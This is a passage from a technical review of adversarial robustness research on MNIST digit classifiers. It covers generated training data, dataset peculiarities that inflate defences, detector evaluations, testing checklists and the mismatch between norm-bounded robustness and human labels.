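On CIFAR-10, diffusion images raised robust accuracy by 7.5 percentage points with the same network architecture, and raised accuracy on clean photographs from 84.9% to 87.0%. The robust accuracy slightly exceeded the 59.5% that an earlier method had reached with extra real photographs. StyleGAN images slightly lowered robust accuracy. But on CelebA faces, a GAN was nearly as useful as a diffusion model, so the advantage of diffusion depends on the dataset.

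The diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as the classifier, so it added no new photographs. The benefit must come from how well the model fills in the space between its training images. This benefit doesn't require a conditional generator, because the diffusion model generated images without labels and a separate classifier, trained on the same photographs, labelled them.

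The gain on ImageNet was only 0.3 points. Sehwag and colleagues added 400,000 diffusion images to the 1.2 million training images, whereas for CIFAR-10 they had added 10 million to 50,000. The experiment therefore does not show whether a much larger generated set would help on ImageNet.

Later work raised the CIFAR-10 figure by using more images, better diffusion models and larger networks. At the same budget of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.1% in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.7% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Because the networks also grew, not all of the rise from 53.1% can be credited to generated data. The 7.5-point gain from 2021 is a cleaner estimate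 of its effect because the architecture stayed the same.

### What a GAN still offers a study on MNIST

A GAN makes an image in one pass through its network, while the diffusion model needed 250. Generating a million CIFAR-10 images with the diffusion model took 23.8 hours on four graphics cards, so the 10 million images for the main experiment would take about ten days at that rate. ImageNet images were slower, taking 26.1 hours for 100,000. Generation time matters less for a fixed training set, which only has to be generated once, than for an experiment that needs new images at every step.

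Searching the latent space takes less compute with a GAN than with a diffusion model. Each gradient passes through one small network to a latent vector of about 100 numbers, whereas in a diffusion model it has to pass through the whole chain of denoising steps. Zhang and colleagues' limits on robustness also depend on sampling that takes little compute.

A GAN is a less dependable source of training data because its images may be too unlike real ones or too similar to each other. An AC-GAN also tends to leave out ambiguous digits. These lie near the boundaries between classes, where training examples matter most for robustness.

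## Which MNIST results come from peculiarities of the dataset?

Some defences work on MNIST only because its images have blank margins and very few grey pixels. One example is Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector for adversarial examples, which uses principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces the 784 pixel values of an image with 784 components, each a weighted sum of pixels, ordered from most to least variation across the training images. The last components are therefore nearly constant across real digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial examples have unusually large values in these components.

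### The blank border

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested this detector and nine others. It measured the average size of each component in real and adversarial digits. The early components matched, but the late ones differed sharply, so the detector caught attackers who were unaware of it.

Carlini and Wagner traced the difference between real and adversarial MNIST images to the pixels around the edge, which are almost always zero in real images. The last 74 principal components depend mainly on these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. An ordinary attack changes pixels all over the image, so it makes some edge pixels slightly nonzero. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, they found no detectable difference between real and adversarial images.

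They attribute the blank border to digits of 24 by 24 pixels centred in a field of 28 by 28. *The MNIST Database*, the dataset's documentation by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, gives the digit size as 20 by 20. The explanation holds for either size, but the correct figure makes the margin wider, with 384 pixels outside a centred box instead of 208. MNIST's makers positioned each digit by its centre of mass, which pushes lopsided digits partly into the margin, so far fewer than 384 components vanish.

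An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid changing the edge pixels. Carlini and Wagner went further and confined the perturbation to the first components. This also defeated Bhagoji and colleagues' defence, which gives the classifier only the first K components. Among 26 fully connected networks with K between 9 and 784, the hardest to fool used 25 components and required almost three times as large a change as the network that used all 784. But an undefended convolutional network was harder to fool than any of them, and reducing a convolutional network's input in the same way did not make it more robust.

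Classifiers also depend on the digit's exact position. *Cold Case* found a rounding error in the original centring procedure that leaves the average centre of mass half a pixel from the middle of the image. Classifiers trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set. Anyone who tests an MNIST classifier on digits from another source should therefore reproduce the error, or some of the mistakes will come from the digits' position.

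### Detectors that fail on photographs

Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector uses the classifier's internal features instead of the pixels. If an attack makes a classifier read a 6 as a 7, the features of the altered 6 should still differ from those of real 7s. The detector measures this with

density(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

where h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, the sum runs over the n training images s of the class that the classifier chose, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A low density raises an alarm.

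The detector, which treats low density as a sign of an adversarial example, worked on MNIST against attackers who did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test photograph with its closest adversarial example and found that the adversarial example had the higher density 80% of the time. Wang, Miller and Kesidis later found a similar difference between the two datasets with a detector of this kind.

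Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by comparing it with training images. This method works well on MNIST even without a neural network. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott and colleagues tested one that compares raw pixels. It labelled 96.9% of clean digits correctly and was 53% accurate under attacks with an L2 budget of 1.5, compared with 8% for an ordinary convolutional network.

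The table gives Carlini and Wagner's results for four detectors. The last column is the average L2 change that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the detector needed to fool both.

| Detector | MNIST, unaware attacker | CIFAR-10, unaware attacker | L2 change on MNIST, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.05 |
| Extra class for adversarial images | 98.5% caught | 70% caught, 40% false alarms | 2.26 |
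| Separate detection network | 98% caught | 70% caught, 40% false alarms | 2.31 |
| Kernel density | effective | ineffective | 3.81 |
| Dropout | 75% caught | 95% caught | 3.68 |

Informed attackers could evade every detector, even on MNIST, though the kernel density detector made them change the digits enough for people to begin to notice.

The dropout detector is an exception to the pattern, because it caught more attacks on photographs than on digits. It classifies an image about 30 times, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner evaded it by fooling many of these random versions at once. To do so, they had to change the images 1.8 times as much on MNIST and about 5 times as much on CIFAR-10, although the altered photographs still looked normal. They considered it the only one of the ten detectors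 they had not completely broken.

### Nearly black-and-white pixels

Most MNIST pixels are either blank or fully inked. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that in an average digit, more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) finds about 82% of pixels near 0 and 8% near 1.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can push a pixel across 0.5 only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8. About 47 of an image's 784 pixels fall in that range, and rounding undoes the changes to all the others. These 47 pixels lie mostly along the edges of strokes, so flipping them makes a stroke slightly thicker or thinner.

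For the linear classifier with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 could lower the score by up to 784 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 23.5. After rounding, 47 flipped pixels can lower it by at most 4.7, even though each changes by a full 1. FGSM and PGD depend on adding up many small changes, and rounding removes most of those changes.

Schmidt and colleagues, whose binary-pixel model describes the same effect, conjectured that thresholding explains many of the successful defences on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues had found direct evidence of it in their own adversarially trained network. Its first layer has 32 filters, but the network uses only three of them, and each of the three has a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight cannot detect a stroke or a corner. It only rescales the image, and with the ReLU that follows, it computes

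ReLU(αx − β)

for constants α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, a blank pixel gives zero, and it still gives zero after an attacker raises it by 0.3. The first layer therefore passes on three copies of the digit, cut off at different brightness levels.

All of this came from adversarial training rather than from a design by Mądry and colleagues. A second network that started from different random weights learned the same kind of first layer. Both networks also learned similar and very uneven biases for the ten digits, perhaps because they had become less likely to predict the classes that are easiest to attack.

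Thresholding explains only part of the network's robustness. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test digit. This may be because such a filter protects only blank pixels. Any change to an inked pixel above the cut-off passes through in full, whereas rounding removes small changes to both blank and inked pixels.

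Schott and colleagues compared the adversarially trained network with an ordinary one that rounds its input. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which masks gradients, so they computed gradients as if there were no rounding and also used attacks that need no gradients. The table reports results for the best attack on each digit.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at L∞ 0.3 | Median L∞ change | Median L2 change | Median pixels changed |
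|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Ordinary, rounded input | 98.5% | 64% | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 |

The medians are the smallest changes that fool each network on half of the digits. By this measure, rounding alone gave as much L∞ robustness as adversarial training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* had already reported in 2017 that the two approaches were similarly robust. But at the usual budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network was 24 percentage points more accurate.

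The adversarially trained network learned to resist changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy falls from 88% at 0.30 to 50% at 0.34. The rounding network's accuracy falls more slowly, from 64% to 50% over the same range. A study that reports accuracy only at 0.3 makes the comparison as favorable as possible to adversarial training.

Neither approach gives much protection under the other norms. Rounding slightly reduces the L2 change needed, and adversarial training reduces the number of pixels.

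*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a simple thresholding model as robust to L∞ changes of up to about 0.5. This would be true if every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, but a few are grey, which lowers the rounding network's median to 0.34.

### Changing the pixel values and keeping the task

MNIST differs from photographs in many ways, so a comparison of the two can't show that pixel values are responsible for the difference in robustness. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the pixel values and kept the images recognisable. They smoothed MNIST digits to create more grey, and pushed the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs towards 0 and 1 with

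x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the photograph is unchanged. At p = 16 a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.91, and at infinite p every pixel is 0 or 1. Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version of the data and tested them on that same version.

With ordinary training, accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed up to p = 16. With PGD training, robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Ordinary networks classified smoothed digits as well as the original ones, but smoothing the digits made PGD-trained networks significantly less robust.

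Certificates also depend on the pixel values. Ding and colleagues applied Wong and Kolter's method to digits that they had rounded in advance, and proved that attacks could raise the error to at most 3.00%, compared with a bound of 37.70% on the original digits. The attacker could still turn the rounded pixels grey, so the classifier had to learn to ignore such changes.

The distance between classes does not fully explain why rounded digits are more resilient to attack than smoothed ones. Rounding pushes pixel values apart, which also pushes the classes apart, so a perturbation of fixed size covers less of the distance between them. To control for this, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and rounded digits until their classes were as close together as those of the most heavily smoothed digits. On their measure of resilience, the smoothed digits then scored 89.6%, the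 original ones 94.9% and the rounded ones 98.5%.

The differences in robustness remained when the attack could move pixels below 0 and above 1. They therefore can't be due only to the fact that a pixel at 0 or 1 can normally move in just one direction, which leaves the attacker fewer options. The experiments show that pixel values strongly affect robustness, but not exactly how.

A harder dataset can share MNIST's main peculiarity. Ding and colleagues used an edge detector to turn the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST into black-and-white line drawings. After ordinary training, networks classified the drawings less accurately than the originals (88.3% compared with 92.7%). But PGD-trained networks had higher robust accuracy on the drawings (86.6% compared with 65.3%).

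### Digits blended with photographs

MNIST results could depend on the task as well as the images, since recognising a digit may be easier to do robustly than recognising a dog or a truck. To separate the effects of task and images, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, averaged MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, pixel by pixel. They trained some networks to classify the digit in the blended image and others to classify the object.

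The experiments used three architectures: a LeNet, a ResNet50 and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. For each architecture, 20 sets of random starting weights were drawn, and a network was trained from each set on every dataset and task, so a lucky start could not favour one dataset or task over another. The digits were enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels and given three colour channels so the same networks could process both digits and photographs.

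Networks start from different accuracies on clean digits and photographs, so Kunhardt and colleagues measured robustness relative to the starting point:

R = (1 / (0.3 · f(0))) · ∫ f(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to 0.3

Here f(ε) is the accuracy under FGSM with an L∞ budget of ε, measured at nine budgets. R is 1 if attacks never lower the accuracy, and 0.5 if the network keeps its full accuracy up to ε = 0.15 and then gets everything wrong. The table gives the average R at the end of training.

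| Images and task | LeNet | ResNet50 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, name the digit | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Blend, name the digit | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Blend, name the object | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, name the object | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

On images that blended a digit with an object, networks were about three to six times as robust when classifying the digit as when classifying the object. Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the task. They also conclude that it depends on the image distribution, because networks doing the same task were more robust on the original images than on the blends.

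The blending complicates both conclusions. Averaging halves the contrast of the digit, so ink and background differ by 0.5 instead of 1. An attacker can then erase the digit completely with a budget of 0.25, compared with 0.5 on MNIST. The lower contrast alone could explain why R falls by about half.

The two tasks also use different parts of the blended image. The digit is a bold shape with nearly uniform ink, while the object is a faint photograph behind it. Switching the label between digit and object therefore also changes the pixel statistics of what the network has to recognise, so the apparent effect of the task may partly come from the pixel-value effect that Ding and colleagues found.

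Kunhardt and colleagues also attacked only with FGSM, which limits the comparison. They argued that a stronger attack was unnecessary because they were not proposing a defence and FGSM already fooled their networks, though they named PGD as a next step. But FGSM takes a single gradient step, which may miss more adversarial examples on one kind of image than on another. R would then partly measure how well FGSM works on each kind.

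Other experiments suggest that the size of this error varies. On an ordinary MNIST network, Schott and colleagues measured a median L∞ change of 0.10 with FGSM and 0.08 with the best of all their attacks. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD. A stronger attack would therefore probably leave MNIST networks ahead of CIFAR-10 networks, but the ratios in the table are unreliable. The results for blended images have no comparable check. The study included no adversarially trained networks, so it also doesn't show whether the task matters for networks trained to resist attacks.

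### Rules for testing a defence

Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that researchers evaluate defences on more than MNIST. They had found that defences tested only on MNIST usually failed on CIFAR-10 in one of three ways: the classifier was inaccurate, the defence could not detect even FGSM, or it was weaker than the other defences. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable second test but thought harder datasets such as ImageNet might become necessary. The line drawings of clothing show that the second dataset should also have more varied pixel values.

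Carlini, Athalye and colleagues compiled a longer checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), based on flaws they had seen in published evaluations. Its most important rule is to use adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because they were tuned against other defences. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence a bare minimum, and they discourage researchers from citing the 2017 study of detectors to justify testing only against such an attacker.

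Several of their checks can reveal a faulty attack without any knowledge of the correct result:

- PGD should succeed more often than FGSM.
- Accuracy should never rise when the budget grows.
- Attacks that use gradients should do better than attacks that don't.
- Doubling the number of steps should not produce more adversarial examples.
- With a large enough budget, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing.

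The last check works because some robustness results are impossible. An L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can be right more than about 10% of the time on ten equally common digits. Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, so a paper that reports a median L2 robustness above 9 must contain an error.

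Against the rounding defence, PGD computes a gradient of zero at almost every point, so it never improves on its starting image. The measured accuracy would stay close to 98.5% at budgets of both 0.3 and 0.5, although the true accuracy at 0.5 cannot exceed 10%. A researcher who tested only at 0.3 might believe the result, but the test at 0.5 proves that the attack is broken. The ATGAN study's figures for an ordinary PGD-trained network break the rule about growing budgets.

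Whether a perturbation budget is large depends on the dataset. People can often still read an MNIST digit after L∞ noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero. Such a plot would also have shown the sudden drop in accuracy after 0.3 in Mądry and colleagues' network. Carlini and colleagues warn that passing every check does not prove a defence sound, and that some of the strongest defences, including that network, had not passed them all.

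The choice of test digits can also affect a result, because the first half of the MNIST test set is harder than the second. *Cold Case* traced the images to their writers and found that high-school students wrote the first 5,001 and 48 census employees wrote the others, which are very clean and contribute little to the total error. A researcher who attacks only the first 1,000 digits to save computing time is therefore testing on the harder half. *The MNIST Database* gives the opposite order, describing the first 5,000 images as cleaner and easier than the rest.

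Researchers have also reused the same 10,000 test digits for decades. *Cold Case* recovered the 50,000 missing test digits, on which a LeNet-type network had an error rate of 1.08%, compared with 0.82% on the public ones. The ranking of classifiers stayed broadly the same. These figures are for clean digits, but researchers could use the recovered digits to test robust accuracy in the same way.

### Can failure on MNIST rule out a defence?

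A common reply to these criticisms is that MNIST remains useful as a filter. A defence that fails on simple digits is unlikely to work on photographs, so a quick test on MNIST can rule it out before a longer experiment. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* takes a similar position, calling MNIST a simple baseline for judging a defence's potential while warning that good results may not carry over to harder tasks.

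We can infer from a successful attack on MNIST that a defence will also fail on photographs when the attack defeats the defence's mechanism and does not depend on anything particular to digits. If a defence only masks gradients, and an attack on MNIST gets around the masking with changes no larger than the defence was claimed to withstand, the same attack should work on photographs. For example, Carlini and Wagner evaded two detectors, one that adds a class and one that adds a network, with about 10% more change on MNIST, and the same method evaded them on CIFAR-10 with less than 5% more.

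A defence should not be rejected just because it fails to improve on a simple baseline on MNIST. Rounding already gives so much L∞ robustness there that a useful method may have little left to add. Extra training data, for example, makes little difference to L∞ robustness on MNIST but raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several percentage points. A researcher who tried it on MNIST first might have abandoned it. The dropout detector would also have looked less promising on digits than it proved to be on photographs.

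The usual L∞ perturbation limit is 0.3 on MNIST, about ten times the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10, so a defence that fails on digits might still withstand attacks at the smaller limit on photographs. A failure on MNIST is a good reason to reject a defence only if the attack stays within the defence's stated limits and succeeds for a reason that also applies to photographs.

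## Does a robust digit classifier see digits as people do?

Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches the digit's original label. This assumes that no change within the perturbation budget alters which digit people see, which can fail at the budgets used on MNIST. Suppose an attacker tries to turn a 1 into a 7 by drawing a bar at the top. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the attacker can give the bar a brightness of 0.3 and dim the original stroke from 1 to 0.7. With a budget of 0.4, the bar reaches 0.4 and the stroke falls to 0.6, so the bar is two thirds as bright as the stroke. Many people would probably read that image as a 7, but a robustness test would still count 7 as an error.

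An image that becomes a different digit for people while the classifier's answer stays the same is called an invariance-based adversarial example. If f is the classifier and o(x) is the label that people give an image, such an example x* made from a correctly classified digit x satisfies

f(x*) = f(x), o(x*) ≠ o(x), ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

People must see x* as a different digit rather than a meaningless shape. The perturbation budget is also necessary, because without it any 8 that the classifier labels as a 3 would count as an altered 3.

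A classifier that labels every image a 3 is perfectly stable, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* points out, but it is wrong about every other digit. Rounding pixels at 0.5 causes a milder form of the same fault. If a 1 is altered by adding a bar with pixel value 0.4 and fading its stroke to 0.6, rounding erases the bar and restores the stroke to full ink, so the altered image becomes identical to the original. The paper shows real pairs of this kind, including a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to people but are the same after rounding.

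The same paper uses Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres to show that ignoring part of the input can by itself cause both kinds of error. Its classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier still answers "inner". An attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, enlarge its ignored coordinates and shrink the others, so that the answer changes to "inner" although the point is still on the outer sphere. An ordinary attack confined to the spheres would find only the second error.

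### Making a digit change class

Tramèr and colleagues built an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that gives a digit a new class. For an L0 budget, it works as follows:

1. It takes a test digit, such as an 8, and the training digits of all other classes, leaving out the least typical 20%.
2. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes the training digits slightly, and picks the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose this is a 3.
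3. It marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than ½ and groups them into clusters.
4. It applies every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
5. An AC-GAN estimates how likely each candidate is as a 3, which helps to discard changes that the new digit does not need.

The last steps halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful images differed from the originals in about 26 pixels, and one 3 became a 5 after only 20 pixels changed. Under an L∞ budget, the algorithm moves every pixel towards the aligned training digit by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

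No step uses the classifier under test, so the same images can test any number of networks, and people need to label them only once. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The table gives the share of altered digits that people read as a different digit.

| Budget | Made by the algorithm | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

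The 55% and 21% may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues say they required 70% of people to agree on the new label. The same five researchers had already reported this part of the study in an earlier paper. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance* gives 48 and 14 changed labels out of 100 by that rule. The 48 adds up to 100 with the other L0 counts, which are 34 digits that kept their label and 18 on which people were split. The higher figures may include every image whose most common label changed.

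### Agreement between classifiers and people

Tramèr and colleagues then gave several classifiers the images that people had relabelled. The table shows how often each classifier gave the new label.

| Classifier | L0 | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training, L∞ | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD training, L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
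| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Defence against L0 changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |

Every robust classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. Agreement was lower at ε = 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to alter a classifier's answer, even when it is large enough to alter a person's.

The evidence for individual classifiers is limited. The middle column is based on about 21 images, so a single image changes the result by almost five percentage points. The result also depends on the choice of undefended network. The undefended baseline in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance* agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 images and none of the L∞ images, which is no better than the network with L∞ PGD training.

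A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the architecture fixed. Tramèr and colleagues trained copies of Mądry and colleagues' network with PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often a network agreed with people on the relabelled images, and even budgets below 0.1 had some effect. Training also reduced agreement at perturbation sizes above the training budget, where it did not make the network robust. A network trained at ε = 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% under PGD at 0.3, but it agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on the relabelled images at 0.3 and above.

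A certificate gives no protection against these errors. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 and proved to have at least 87% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images that the algorithm made at this budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Both agreement rates equal the share of images that people still gave the original label, so the classifier almost never gave the new label when people chose one. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's label stays the same, and keeping that label is a mistake when the digit has changed.

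### Why no single budget works

The trade-off arises because norms do not match human judgement. Moving a 3 sideways by one pixel changes at least two pixels in every row it crosses, or at least 40 for a digit 20 pixels tall, yet it is still a 3. Changing 20 well-chosen pixels can make it a 5. A classifier stable only for changes of up to 10 pixels may misread the shifted 3, while one stable for all changes of up to 40 pixels must label the 5 as a 3.

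Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people see the image x as a different digit. A robust classifier keeps the same label for x under every change up to a fixed size, called the budget. If the budget is below ε*(x), the classifier may still misread x after a change that exceeds the budget but leaves the digit the same to people. If the budget is above ε*(x), the classifier gives the same label to x and to an image that people see as a different digit, so at least one of those labels is wrong.

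A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classification. Under a perfect measure, any two 3s would be closer to each other than either is to any other digit, so one could store a single example of each digit and correctly label every new image by its nearest example.

The argument doesn't apply to images for which ε is smaller than ε*(x). At ε = 0.3, neither the algorithm nor the human editor could change the label of most digits, so 0.3 may be a reasonable budget for many of them, although a more skilful attacker might change more. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance* found some pairs of digits easier to confuse than others, so a budget that suits one digit may be too large for another. The argument also can't explain the experimental finding that training at budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement, since few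 digits are likely to change class within such a small budget.

Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1, to explain how a classifier can be stable over such large changes and still score well on the test set. One number in each image has a size of ½, and its sign defines the class. Another has a size of 1, and its sign nearly always matches the class in the cleaned-up data that researchers collect, but only about half the time in the wider world. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.99 can reverse the first sign but not the second. A classifier that relies only on the second number therefore has high robust accuracy, but it is wrong whenever the attacker has changed the true class.

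MNIST has similar shortcuts. The number of pixels brighter than ½ helps to identify an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel hardly affect it, but people do not recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. The digits are also centred and upright, so the dataset contains few of the in-between images that would expose such a shortcut. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks' labels matched people's more often. With large perturbation budgets, the networks still did worse than an undefended one.

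Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried a more direct remedy in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They trained a network with Mądry and colleagues' architecture on data that included images altered enough to change their class, then tested it on 100 of the images that Tramèr and colleagues had made by hand.

| Training | Robust accuracy, PGD at ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people on altered digits |
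|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD and 500 relabelled images together | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Combined training was a compromise that did not remove the trade-off. By Rauter and colleagues' calculation, it is the best of the three choices if between 43% and 90% of attacks are invariance-based. The results also depended on the order of training and the source of the labels. Adding the relabelled images only after PGD training lowered robust accuracy to 52.1%. Ten people had labelled the 500 images, and when Rauter and colleagues used the algorithm's intended labels instead, an ordinary network's accuracy on clean digits fell to 7.9%. The algorithm often fails to change which digit people see, so its intended labels are often wrong, much like the labels requested from a GAN during an attack.

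*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) replaces the norm with a measure of change that depends on the image and the direction, so that moving towards another class uses up the budget faster. The paper proves that the true label can't change within a budget of 1, so any change in a classifier's answer within that budget is a real error. The guarantee depends on knowing which directions lead to another class.

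### Images on which two classifiers disagree

All the tests so far start from a real digit and stay close to it. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) started from random noise and searched for images that two classifiers read as different digits. At least one classifier must be wrong about such an image, so the search needs no perturbation budget and no assumption about the correct label. People judged the images afterwards.

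To make classifier A see a 3 and classifier B a 7, the search raises the score

min{ p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) }

where p_A(3) is A's probability that the image contains a 3. The score is high only if each classifier detects its own digit and rejects the other's. Golan and colleagues adapted the classifiers to give a separate probability for each digit, because a person may see two digits in an image, or none.

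One study compared nine MNIST classifiers and chose 20 images for each of the 36 possible pairs of classifiers. Thirty people saw these 720 images and 100 ordinary test digits, and rated how likely it was that each digit from 0 to 9 was present. The closer a classifier's probabilities were to these ratings, the better it scored.

When two ordinary networks disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, even if one network had also been trained on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs. Images made with the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L2 changes showed traces of real digits, and people tended to see the digit that network predicted. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for both digits and small photographs, people tended to agree with adversarially trained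 networks over ordinary ones, but often could not recognise the image when two adversarially trained networks disagreed. On MNIST, the finding about two adversarially trained networks comes from a single pair, one trained against L2 changes and the other against L∞ changes.

The norm used in adversarial training made a large difference. The L2-trained network came fourth in predicting people's ratings, while the L∞-trained one was significantly worse, in the same group as the ordinary networks. The ABS model, which classifies an image by finding the digit whose generative model best reproduces it, came first. When ABS and an ordinary or adversarially trained network classified an image differently, people almost always recognised the digit ABS had chosen.

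Golan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the ABS model's lead. ABS has a separate network for each digit, but ten separate ordinary networks did not help. Features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs did not help either, and starting the search from real digits instead of noise left the ranking unchanged. Gradient masking is also unlikely to explain the lead, because masked gradients could not have guided the search from noise to a confident answer. Still, ABS predicted a person's ratings less well than the average of the other 29 people did, and on ordinary test digits it did worse than the networks that only learn to assign labels.

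These results are consistent with the robustness measured by PGD, because adversarial training constrains a classifier's answers only near real images. Reznik and colleagues point out that it gives no direct guidance about where class boundaries should lie elsewhere. They also found poor agreement between people and robust ImageNet classifiers when they repeated the experiment.

Digits suit these experiments because people nearly always agree on what an unaltered digit is, so a disagreement after an alteration is informative. People can also answer by pressing the key for the digit they see, whereas Golan and colleagues, when they used photographs, had to teach people which key stood for which object. Two digits can also be meaningfully compared pixel by pixel once they are aligned, which Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm requires. One drawback is that people produce handwriting through their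 own movements, so they may recognise it differently from other objects.

Even a digit may not have a single correct label. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to generate 19,943 digits near the boundaries between classes, and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people. For more than half of the images, people gave more than one answer. Each image received only about six judgements, so a single slip could put it in this group, but individual differences were also partly predictable. A network adjusted to one person's answers was about 5 percentage points better at predicting that person's answers than a network adjusted to the whole group.

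Ordinary MNIST networks give little indication of which digits people will find ambiguous. Wei and colleagues found that the correlation between one network's uncertainty and people's was 0.08 after ordinary training and 0.74 after training on the new images. A test with one label per image does not detect this difference, because a classifier that is confident about an ambiguous digit can score as well as one that is appropriately unsure.

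### Blur, brightness and shifts

People can also read digits after much larger changes than norm budgets allow, as long as the changes are not chosen to mislead them. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 corruptions, chosen from a list of 31, to the MNIST test digits, including noise, blur, fog, rotation and shifts. They set the strength of each corruption so that networks made errors but the digit stayed readable. They judged readability by eye and did not run a formal study with other people.

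MNIST-C measures average accuracy under fixed changes, whereas robust accuracy measures accuracy under the worst change within a set limit. MNIST-C needs no attack, so a weak attack can't inflate the result. Across clean and corrupted digits, an ordinary network averaged 91.2%, ABS 82.5%, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network 80.1%, and a second PGD-trained network 78.9%.

| Test digits | Ordinary network | Mądry and colleagues | Second PGD-trained network |
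|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 10.4% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% | 80.2% |
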